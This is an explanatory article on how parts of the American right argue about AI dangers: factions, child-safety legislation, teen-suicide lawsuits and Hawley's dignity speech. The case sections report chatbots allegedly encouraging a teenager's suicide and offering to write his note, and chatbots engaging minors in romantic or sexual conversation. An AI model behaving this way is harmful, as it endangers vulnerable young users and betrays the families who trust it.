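# Conservative and populist-right arguments about the dangers of AI

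## Who on the American right warns about AI, and when did they start?

Since 2023, part of the American right has argued that artificial intelligence is dangerous if companies can build and sell it without limits. Senators, governors, podcasters, pastors and policy researchers make this case. Some point to chatbots that harm children. Others worry about jobs, human dignity, the powers of the states, or a few technology companies that answer to nobody. A rival part of the right, led by investors close to President Donald Trump, thinks the greater danger is building AI too slowly and losing to China. Both camps support the Republican Party, and since January 2025 they have fought over the Trump administration's AI policy.

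### Frames and terms

Much of the dispute depends on framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that selects what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a company's chatbot every night that he wants to die, and his parents know nothing about it. In this framing the victim is a child, the culprit is the company, and the obvious remedies are age checks and a right to sue. If an insurer rents the same chatbot to answer its phones and closes its call centre, the victim is a worker, the employer shares the blame, and people propose retraining or limits on replacing staff. If Chinese hackers steal the model behind the chatbot, the victim is the nation, and people propose security rules and export controls.

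Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley of Missouri both speak constantly of the threat from China, but they disagree about how to respond. Cruz warned in September 2025 that a Chinese victory in AI could bring a world order "built on surveillance and coercion", and concluded that American developers need relief from federal rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Hawley wants to restrict the companies instead. His bill would ban trade with China in AI technology and stop American firms from investing in Chinese AI, according to Mitchell (2026), *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*.

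A few technical terms come up in all these arguments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; in 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is a major worry for the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

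Politicians use the word "existential" loosely. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice president, asked an audience in London about an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Fortune (2024) reported that Harris was shifting the focus of a summit on future catastrophes to present harms. Conservatives later made the same shift, but focused on harms to children instead of the elderly.

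Preemption, in this debate, means a federal rule overriding state AI laws. It became the main procedural dispute on the right because Congress had passed no broad AI law and states had begun writing their own.

### The groups

Observers divide the right in different ways. Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative Daily Signal, found four coalitions competing for Trump's attention: tech accelerationists, populists, a pro-family group and a national security group. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) counts three camps and groups populists and religious conservatives together as "Skeptics". *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which covers the left as well, separates a "Tech Right" from "MAGA Populists". The count depends largely on whether people are sorted by their goals or their motives, since populists and religious conservatives back many of the same laws but have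 different worries.

The populist right sets ordinary people against a corporate and political elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, asks first who is in charge. He told Mitchell that the White House technology office is "basically captive to the tech ‘Broligarchs’", and that young people are abandoning Trump because AI is closing off entry-level jobs. In an interview quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, he likened the technology billionaires to atheistic 11-year-old boys. Hawley made a similar argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. According to *The right’s looming war over AI*, a column in the evangelical magazine WORLD, he said that AI "threatens the common man’s liberty" and that its present course entrenches people who already hold the most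 power.

Social conservatives put family, religion and moral order first. Michael Toscano, who runs the technology initiative of the Institute for Family Studies, disagrees with technology companies that treat AI as a fragile thing that rules might break. He told Mitchell that the fragile things are family life and the well-being of children. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told her that the two sides disagree over "what it means to flourish as a human being". Some objections are theological. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that many evangelicals believe God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a *War Room* contributor who wrote *Dark Aeon*, calls the project of building a greater mind blasphemous.

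Religious concern about AI does not always lead to calls to slow it down. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers urged caution in a letter to the White House, but added that they did not want the AI revolution to slow. They wanted it to accelerate "responsibly", a word that leaves most of the policy questions open.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want rapid AI development and few rules. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out its beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He supports accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible with few restrictions. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that follow from withholding it a form of murder.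 This argument holds only if AI saves more lives than it takes, which critics doubt. Under the heading "Lies", Andreessen also lists claims that technology takes our jobs, corrupts our children, impairs our humanity and threatens our future. By late 2025, two years after he published the manifesto, other conservatives were making similar claims about AI.

Free-market Republicans reach similar policies because they distrust government. Cruz is the leading example and an early one. In June 2023 he said that Congress "doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing in this area", as Nextgov reported in *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation* (2023). That September, in an opening statement that the Senate Commerce Committee released and Vote Smart also carries, he compared fears of AI to old panics over automobiles, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines. He argued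 that people adapted each time and that the new machines created jobs. He also accused the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, of abusing its authority by investigating OpenAI based on "fearmongering and fanciful speculation".

The typewriter analogy is weak because a typewriter could not learn new tasks or talk with a child. A list of panics that came to nothing also leaves out technologies that did need rules, such as cars. Like Bannon, Cruz believes that rich men in AI are trying to influence Washington for their own advantage, though he thinks they want to write regulation, while Bannon thinks they want to escape it. Cruz opposed a bill by a fellow Republican, Senator John Thune of South Dakota, that would have had a federal standards agency watch for dangerous AI activity. He said such bills came out of far-fetched warnings by "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs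 and their corporate allies", Government Technology reported.

Many people don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Cruz promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, which the Senate Commerce Committee presented as a model of targeted regulation. His own main proposal, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply to have federal rules waived or modified, yet he promoted it with the phrase "defending human dignity", which is common among social conservatives. Dean Ball, the main writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, sat on a panel about technology and the family at the same conference where Hawley spoke, and cautioned that a tiny error could send the country "down a deeply wrong path". Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, whom Nicastro counts as more "establishment" figures, share the populists'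 doubts.

Specialists disagree about which camp some groups belong to. Nicastro describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers among the Skeptics, but Gage lists it as a pro-AI ally of the network that Andreessen helps to fund. The size of each camp is also unclear. Tim Estes, whose company AngelQ builds AI products for children, told Mitchell that the groups opposed to acceleration make up "80% plus" of Trump's base, but he cited no survey and has a stake in the outcome.

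### What conservatives said in 2023 and 2024

An early warning to a large conservative audience came on Fox News in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tucker Carlson, then the network's star host, interviewed Elon Musk, who called AI more dangerous than cars or rockets and said he was a "big fan" of regulating it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Fox News' own report, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, quotes Musk as saying that AI, however small the probability, "has the potential of civilizational destruction".

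Carlson shared Musk's alarm but focused on political bias more than existential risk. On the morning of the broadcast, he compared AI to nuclear weapons, then said the "deeper problem" was that it would "control our understanding of reality". He worried less about a machine escaping its makers' control than about one obeying progressive makers who had trained it to lie. This concern lasted longer on the right than Musk's did. (Carlson also wrongly described ChatGPT as a product of Microsoft and Google. It belonged to OpenAI, a Microsoft partner and a competitor of Google.)

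Musk used the interview to announce his own remedy, a truthful rival to ChatGPT. He had registered a new AI company in March and had called for a halt to AI development only weeks earlier. His commercial motive does not make his warning false, but it does make him an awkward founder for any movement against unchecked AI, and by 2025 the populists counted him among their chief opponents.

Hawley went further into policy than anyone else on the populist side. On 7 June 2023 Axios' *Scoop* (2023) published an outline that he was circulating to colleagues. It had five principles:

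- a right for individuals to sue over harm from AI models
- stiff fines for models that collect sensitive personal data without consent
- limits on offering or advertising AI to children
- a ban on importing AI technology from China and on helping China develop it
- a licence requirement for anyone who creates generative AI, the kind that produces text or images

From the start, the warnings covered children and China and came with a demand for licences, which most conservatives would ordinarily call big government. Hawley said the rules were urgent because lobbying had defeated similar ones for social media, and he predicted that AI companies would "circle the wagons" in the same way.

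In July Hawley's subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two senior computer scientists who have warned of a long-term danger that AI could escape human control. Hawley, a populist, contributed a *Wall Street Journal* article to the printed record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT's output takes on human workers.

On 8 September, Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, announced a joint framework for an AI law (Inside Privacy, 2023). The text published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal narrowed the licence to "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4 and to systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent body would issue licences to developers, who would have to manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents. The body could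 audit companies, would track effects on employment, and might share enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Victims could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The senators also proposed export controls against China and Russia, and "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

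It was a remarkable document for a Republican to sign. Blumenthal hoped for detailed legislation by the end of the year, but by the following summer the United States still had no broad rules on AI.

The party was moving the other way. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used national security powers to scrutinise the riskiest commercial systems, though most of it, by Fortune's account, concerned the government's own use of AI. Trump soon promised at a rally to cancel it. Defense One (2024) reported that he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, so even his campaign recognised one danger of AI, the one Carlson had named.

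The Republican Party included the promise to repeal Biden's order in the platform it formally adopted on 15 July 2024. The passage on AI is two sentences long, between cryptocurrency and space exploration in a list headed "Champion Innovation". It calls Biden's order "dangerous" and accuses it of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, Republicans promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage doesn't mention children or jobs. TIME found AI experts who were worried about the repeal, but Fortune noted at the time that AI was not yet among voters' top concerns. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

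The warnings of 2023 and 2024 were isolated. Carlson feared manipulation, Musk feared annihilation but was founding an AI company, and Hawley's closest ally on the subject was a Democrat. Other Republicans were interested in regulation. Thune had his bill, and Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young joined a working group under the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer. This was ordinary bipartisan committee work, and none of these men spoke for an organised conservative constituency. When the party wrote the opposite position into its platform, there was little coverage of any public fight over it.

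Reporters follow senators and television hosts, so worry about AI could have spread in churches or among parents for some time before anyone wrote about it. Ehrett (2026) recalls in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that Republicans had already spent years attacking technology companies over child abuse material and the suppression of conservative speech. In 2024 hardly anyone had yet directed that anger at AI.

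### 2025: the quarrel moves inside

Some of the companies' owners and investors changed sides first. During the 2024 campaign Musk, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and Horowitz read the platform's pledge aloud on a podcast and called it a good plan. Musk stood behind Trump at the inauguration in January 2025, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google. Trump rescinded Biden's order the same day. Within the week he signed his own, which required officials to review everything done under the old one and suspend whatever conflicted with a policy of promoting "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", as Fortune (2025) reported. David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's AI "czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became its senior adviser on AI.

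Objecting to federal AI policy became politically riskier for conservatives after January 2025, because it meant opposing Trump's own appointees. Under Biden, they could attack Silicon Valley and the White House together.

Some on the right played down the conflict between its technology and populist wings. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a "tech–family alliance" in which technology would make it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist who had warned in 2024 that hasty rules would entrench the largest companies, told an industry summit that there was no deep tension between the two wings. Farrell argues in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* that when a politician keeps insisting a tension is unimportant, it is probably urgent. The conflict was plain by the summer, when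 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

The split was visible on one day that September. While Hawley and other speakers denounced the industry at the National Conservatism Conference in a Washington hotel, the White House was preparing a dinner for two dozen technology leaders. At the dinner, Zuckerberg sat next to Trump, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked the president for being "pro-business, pro-innovation". At the conference, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, drew on most of the right's frames when he called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith, and threats to our kids".

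The most careful attempt at a middle position appeared that November, in the America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025). Veterans of Trump's first administration founded the institute. Its experts reject as failures both "onerous regulations", which they liken to the environmental campaigns they say ruined American nuclear power in the 1970s, and "blind optimism", or acceleration without guardrails. They want America to outpace the world in AI, but warn that unchecked AI could spread pornographic companion chatbots (used as friends, confidants or romantic partners) among children, displace workers on a large scale, and hand the future to transhumanists, who aim to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology.

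The institute's agenda covers children, workers and the nation, but its proposals for children are much firmer than those for workers. For children it proposes compulsory age verification, a ban on conversations with minors about sex or suicide, and a duty on companies to report dangerous exchanges to parents and the government. For workers it proposes better labour statistics, apprenticeships and voluntary guidance on reliable AI agents. Builders of high-priority infrastructure would get a "Gold Permit" in place of all other federal permits. The coalition already agrees on protecting children, but populists and investors want different things on jobs, and there the institute offers measures too mild to provoke opposition. The child-safety plan is also hard to reconcile with the institute's condemnation of mass surveillance, because companies would have to monitor many harmless conversations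 to find the dangerous ones.

The compromise did not keep the sides together. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to draft a federal law to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. DeSantis and Hawley objected publicly. The next month Bannon told Mitchell that the struggle over AI was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", and an administration official agreed that few issues were more contentious. During 2026 more than 60 Trump allies joined an appeal amid what The American Conservative called a conservative backlash against the administration's AI policy.

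Ehrett, who sides with the social conservatives, says their alliance with the technology industry is over. He thinks it was bound to fail because the partners hold rival views of what a person is. His evidence is wider access to abortion pills, more online gambling, and a government whose position on AI is far from the public's. This shows that social conservatives have been losing, but not that they have left the alliance. Farrell points out that the older alliance of free-marketeers and traditionalists lasted for decades despite many tensions between them. And in January 2026 Toscano asked for a part in policymaking, through a White House working group on technology and the family and a council where Kratsios would have to hear from religious Americans.

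## Why is harm to children a leading conservative argument against unchecked AI?

Nearly every Republican who argues about AI agrees that children need protection from it. In September 2025 Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference that protecting children "should be our lodestar" when writing rules, according to his Senate office's *ICYMI* (2025). Three months later Trump ordered a challenge to state AI laws, but the White House said it would leave the states' child-safety laws alone, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026). Republicans who want to save jobs from AI must first argue with the party's free-marketeers about whether that is the government's business, but they can usually skip that argument when they want to stop a chatbot from discussing suicide with a 13-year-old. The disagreement may return once someone drafts a bill.

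### How the argument runs

Conservatives argue that companies design companion chatbots to keep people talking, because long and frequent conversations bring in subscriptions, advertising or data. A companion is always available, can draw on earlier conversations and seldom disagrees. They say children grow attached to it and bring it troubles they would otherwise have taken to a parent. A chatbot that keeps agreeing may confirm a child's worst ideas or encourage the child to keep them secret. The company keeps the money it made even if the child comes to harm, and the family is left to bear the loss.

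Conservatives and their allies have made each of these claims in public. The sponsors of the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to keep minors away from AI companions, wrote in its findings that these products can manipulate emotions "in ways that exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that children were turning to bots instead of "working with professionals or relying on their families". When a Senate committee voted on the bill in April 2026, Hawley said that no amount of profit justified destroying families (Medill, 2026).

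The claim about design fits apps that companies market as friends or lovers better than it fits ChatGPT, which many children use for homework. In a survey of 1,511 parents of schoolchildren, published in the National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026), 56% said their child already used chatbots, rising to 68% among parents of high-school pupils. These figures show that use is common, but not that children become attached. The claim that chatbots displace parents is even harder to prove, since a lonely child may turn to a chatbot because nobody at home is listening. Courts have only begun to decide whether companies must pay for any harm.

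### Parents, pornography and social media

Social conservatives hold that parents have the first right to shape a child's mind, ahead of the state and well ahead of any company. In their view, a chatbot that talks privately with a child every night is a rival source of advice that the parents never chose. Joe Allen of *War Room* added a populist complaint, warning Woolf's readers not to trust the industry so much that they "hand over their children's minds to tech oligarchs".

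Religious conservatives also had existing pornography laws to copy. Starting in 2022, Louisiana, Texas and other states required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The campaign against online pornography has since extended to AI tools that make nude or sexualised images. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that turn ordinary photographs into nude images, according to The Washington Stand's *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate* (2026). The Washington Stand, which belongs to a Christian lobbying group called the Family Research Council, also reported that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had produced 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. Many of the victims are adult women, so the campaign is not only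 about child safety.

Experience with social media made the issue feel urgent. Joel Thayer argued in the Daily Signal article *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026) that families are seeing the same addictive behaviour as before, with potentially worse consequences, and that parents feel overwhelmed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, Hawley's Democratic partner, said at the April vote that after years of hearing social media companies promise to regulate themselves, "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office.

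Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a rush to "protect the children", and that lawmakers are now applying to chatbots the age checks and blanket bans that were ineffective for social media. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Congress never passed the main social media proposals, so the federal record can't show which side is right.

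### The cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. The chats on record include romantic and sexual messages between Sewell and a character modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, which asked him to come home in their last exchange. Garcia alleged that the company designed the app to make children dependent and that the app caused her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case will not produce a verdict on whether the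 app caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose assistant, not a companion. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In September, Matthew told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that the chatbot had encouraged his son and offered to write his suicide note. The family has the chat logs. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because attachment tends to produce long conversations. But in its court response in November 2025, the company denied causing the death, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had pointed him towards help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the logs may be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help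 and still encourage suicide in other messages.

Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference, as fact, that ChatGPT had "encouraged a troubled teenager to commit suicide", before the court had ruled on that claim. He also said that Meta had approved "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, and for this he had stronger evidence. Reuters had published parts of an internal Meta rulebook in August 2025 that permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

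The Meta rules are the best-documented evidence in the conservative case, although no child's death has been linked to them. They show what Meta's staff approved in writing before a reporter asked about them, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations with real children.

More families have come forward since. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl from Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. According to Thayer, state attorneys general have also sued some of the largest AI companies.

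### The remedies

Conservatives mostly propose four remedies: liability, age verification, a ban on AI companions for minors, and a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human.

Under liability law, a family sues after the harm and must show that the company sold a defective product or broke its duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), and that this caused the injury. If enough families win, changing the design becomes cheaper than paying damages. This appeals to people who distrust regulators, because a jury hears the case and no new agency is needed. But lawsuits are slow, and causation is unusually hard to prove in cases of suicide. Companies can also argue that chatbot output is speech, or that Section 230 protects them. The Section 230 defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own system generated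 the text.

The GUARD Act combines the other three remedies. Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the committee later rewrote it. The current text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require companies that offer AI companions to freeze every existing account until the user proved they were an adult. Proof could be a government identity document, a bank, phone or app-store account based on one, or another commercially reasonable method. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would then have to block anyone they identified as a minor.

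Disclosure would apply to all consumer chatbots, not only companions. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and could never claim to be a person or a licensed therapist. This is the easiest remedy to implement and probably the weakest, because a child can know that a character is software and still love it. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that its characters' words were made up when Sewell was using it.

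The bill would also make it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves. Fines would run up to $250,000 per offence. The federal attorney general could seek civil penalties up to the same amount for breaches of the age and disclosure rules, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop those breaches. The bill would give parents no new right to sue. It would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well as it does.

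The bill's ban would plainly have covered the chatbot character Sewell used. It is less clear whether it would have covered Adam's use of ChatGPT, because a companion under the new definition must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The criminal clause applies to general chatbots, but prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 with bereaved parents in the room. The vote was 22–0, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, which makes a floor vote possible but not certain. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, has a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. Some states have moved faster. In June, New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up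 to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

### State laws and H.R. 7757

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who was a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, has made the conservative case for leaving child protection to the states. In the summer of 2025 she learned that Congress might bar states from regulating AI for a decade, just after her legislature had passed AI measures to protect children and adjourned for two years. She told Woolf that she wanted Texas to stay a "light touch" state, but that "we don’t beta-test on our kids". She objected that a federal ban would have removed the state's protections when Congress had passed none to replace them.

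The usual objection to state laws is that fifty sets of rules are a nuisance. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot-safety bills by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without doing much for children. That is a fair argument for a single national standard, if the standard is good.

H.R. 7757, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, was the House Republicans' attempt at such a standard. It combines 12 bills. It would require online platforms to keep "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer parental controls, including for AI chatbots. A House committee advanced it in March 2026 on a party-line vote.

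Critics said it favoured the companies. The National Parents Union, a network of parent groups, argued that the March version would override stronger state laws, abolish the duty of care behind families' lawsuits and exempt chatbots that were "incidental" to a company's main service. It also objected that companies would be responsible only for users they knew to be minors or wilfully avoided identifying as minors. Companies that didn't know their users' ages would then have little reason to find out.

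The charge about state law became much weaker in June, when the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, rewrote the bill to allow stricter state laws. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling". The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Opponents continued to raise their other objections. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, said that companies would use the weaker federal standard as a shield in court. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also opposes the House bill. She wants her own Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The dispute over regulation therefore does not simply follow party lines.

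That same month, the White House offered Congress federal child-safety laws, including age verification, in return for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Thayer accepts such a trade in principle but writes that "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". The Institute for Family Studies has less faith in the White House. It says the administration broke a promise early in 2026 by telling Utah Republicans that a state bill requiring frontier AI companies to publish plans to reduce harm to children was "unfixable". The bill also covered harm to the general public, so the administration could answer that it was never purely a child-safety bill.

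On 5 August a Senate panel unanimously sent the Kids Online Safety Act to the floor, Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the panel advanced four proposals that day, some aimed at chatbots, and that several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless". Senator John Curtis of Utah offered a milder option in June, when he introduced the SAFE KIDS Act with Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the bill as emphasizing privacy and parental control.

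Any of these bills that this Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most of the bills have Democratic sponsors and could return, but Republicans will no longer decide which version gets a vote.

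### How well does the argument hold up?

A handful of deaths, however dreadful, cannot show how dangerous chatbots are to children. Judging that requires knowing how many children use them, how many come to harm, and roughly how many would have come to harm anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Large as it is, that figure measures only how many people in distress confide in ChatGPT. Some of them may be alive because of those conversations, and the figure doesn't measure how many got better or worse.

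Conservatives can reasonably reply that the companies hold the logs needed to answer the question, and that families see them only after a death or a lawsuit. Product liability law also allows an injured family to recover without first establishing a national rate of injury. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the GUARD Act, grants that some systems have had troubling interactions with minors. This reply is a strong argument for liability and the criminal clause, but a weaker one for a nationwide ban, which would also take AI companions away from children who are not harmed by them.

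Age checks also burden adults, because a company must check everyone's age to keep out minors. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government identity document or account at a major bank, and that others will give up a lawful service rather than show identification. The first draft of the GUARD Act would have required checks for nearly every public chatbot, and the committee narrowed them to companion chatbots after such criticism. A law can create the same problem without explicitly requiring age checks. EFF's Joe Mullin argues that H.R. 7757 would push platforms towards identity documents and face scans, because they would be liable if they failed to treat teenagers as teenagers.

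Hawley answers that "we don’t let kids drive or drink", and adults accept having to show ID for those. But a website, unlike a bartender, may keep a copy of the ID. The GUARD Act would limit the data companies collect, forbid them to share or sell it, and require them to delete it when they no longer need it. Those rules would reduce the risk but could not prevent every breach.

The constitutional question is closer than either side suggests. The Texas pornography ruling helps conservatives because the Court accepted some burden on adults in order to keep sexual material from minors. But most conversations with companions are not sexual, and minors have speech rights of their own. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, wrote that the state's studies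 showed correlation, not causation. Defenders of a companion ban would need better evidence than California had, but they have no figure for how often companions harm children.

The objection that the GUARD Act overrides parents is awkward for conservatives. EFF gives the examples of a mother who wants her shy son to practise conversation with a chatbot and a soldier who sets up an AI storyteller for a child at home, and the Act has no exception for either. Supporters can reply that parents can't authorise a 12-year-old to drive either, and that requiring parental permission does little good when few parents can read thousands of messages. But this means letting the state overrule parents for their children's good, which social conservatives usually resist. Curtis's approach of giving parents more control fits their principles better, though it leaves daily supervision to the parents Thayer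 describes as overwhelmed.

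## Why do conservatives say AI threatens human dignity?

Conservatives who appeal to human dignity object to what the AI industry is trying to build and why. Their complaint is wider than the one behind child-safety bills, which would leave adults free to use any AI they like. They say that some of the industry's leaders are transhumanists, and that people who want to overcome human limits will come to treat ordinary human beings as obsolete. Hawley made the political case in his speech to the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025. Contributors to Bannon's *War Room*, two evangelical ministers and Pope Leo XIV have raised different religious objections.

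### Hawley's speech

Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic written about four thousand years ago. Gilgamesh grows afraid of death and looks for a plant that restores youth. He finds it, but a snake eats it, and he goes home mortal. Hawley drew the moral that our dignity is "bound up with our frailty". He said that, in the language of the Bible, "we are creatures, not deities", and that there is no shame in that.

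Hawley then accused Silicon Valley's "tech barons" of taking up the king's quest. They say AI "will save the world", a phrase from the title of a 2023 essay by Andreessen. Hawley thought money alone could not explain such "religious fervor", and he traced it to Julian Huxley, an English biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would direct evolution and leave everyone else behind.

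In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. Human dignity belongs to people as they are, with frail bodies, limited minds and deaths to come.
2. Transhumanists want to overcome these limits, which all people have in common.
3. Replacing what is common to people means replacing common people.
4. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.
5. The republic and the transhumanist project therefore "cannot coexist".
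6. AI, on its present course, advances that project and so undermines the republic.

Hawley's argument depends most on the claim that replacing common limits means replacing common people. Without that claim, he would only be complaining about rich eccentrics, and he said he had no reason to care if a billionaire spent his fortune trying to live forever.

The claim is persuasive partly because the meaning of "common" shifts from "shared" to "ordinary". The prepared text lists "common limits, common weaknesses, common lives" and "common loves" as things transhumanists want to leave behind. (Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*, has "common laws" instead, which may be a mishearing.) But spectacles, vaccines and anaesthetics all overcame shared limits without replacing anyone, and ordinary people use them.

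Hawley therefore needed a reason to think that the next technologies will be different. He said that the billionaires' health regimens would never reach most people, which is possible, though many expensive treatments have become cheap. He also said that farmers, assembly-line workers and builders "live by their bodies" and would have no place in a utopia "where all is silicon". This second reason is better, because if machines do the work, their owners no longer need the workers, who are left with little bargaining power. But that would be true whether or not the owners wanted to extend their lives.

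Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, made a more careful version of the case in *Foreign Policy* in 2004. He argued that human enhancement could damage a republic without replacing anyone, because equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in looks or intelligence. If some people turn themselves into something superior, they may claim superior rights, and those who can't afford to follow will have to live under them.

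His argument is about altered human beings, though, and chatbots don't alter people's genes. Hawley tried to connect genetic modification to AI by predicting a caste system in which "genetically modified" people rule over everyone else with AI's help. He did not explain how AI would bring this about, and the prediction is the weakest part of the speech.

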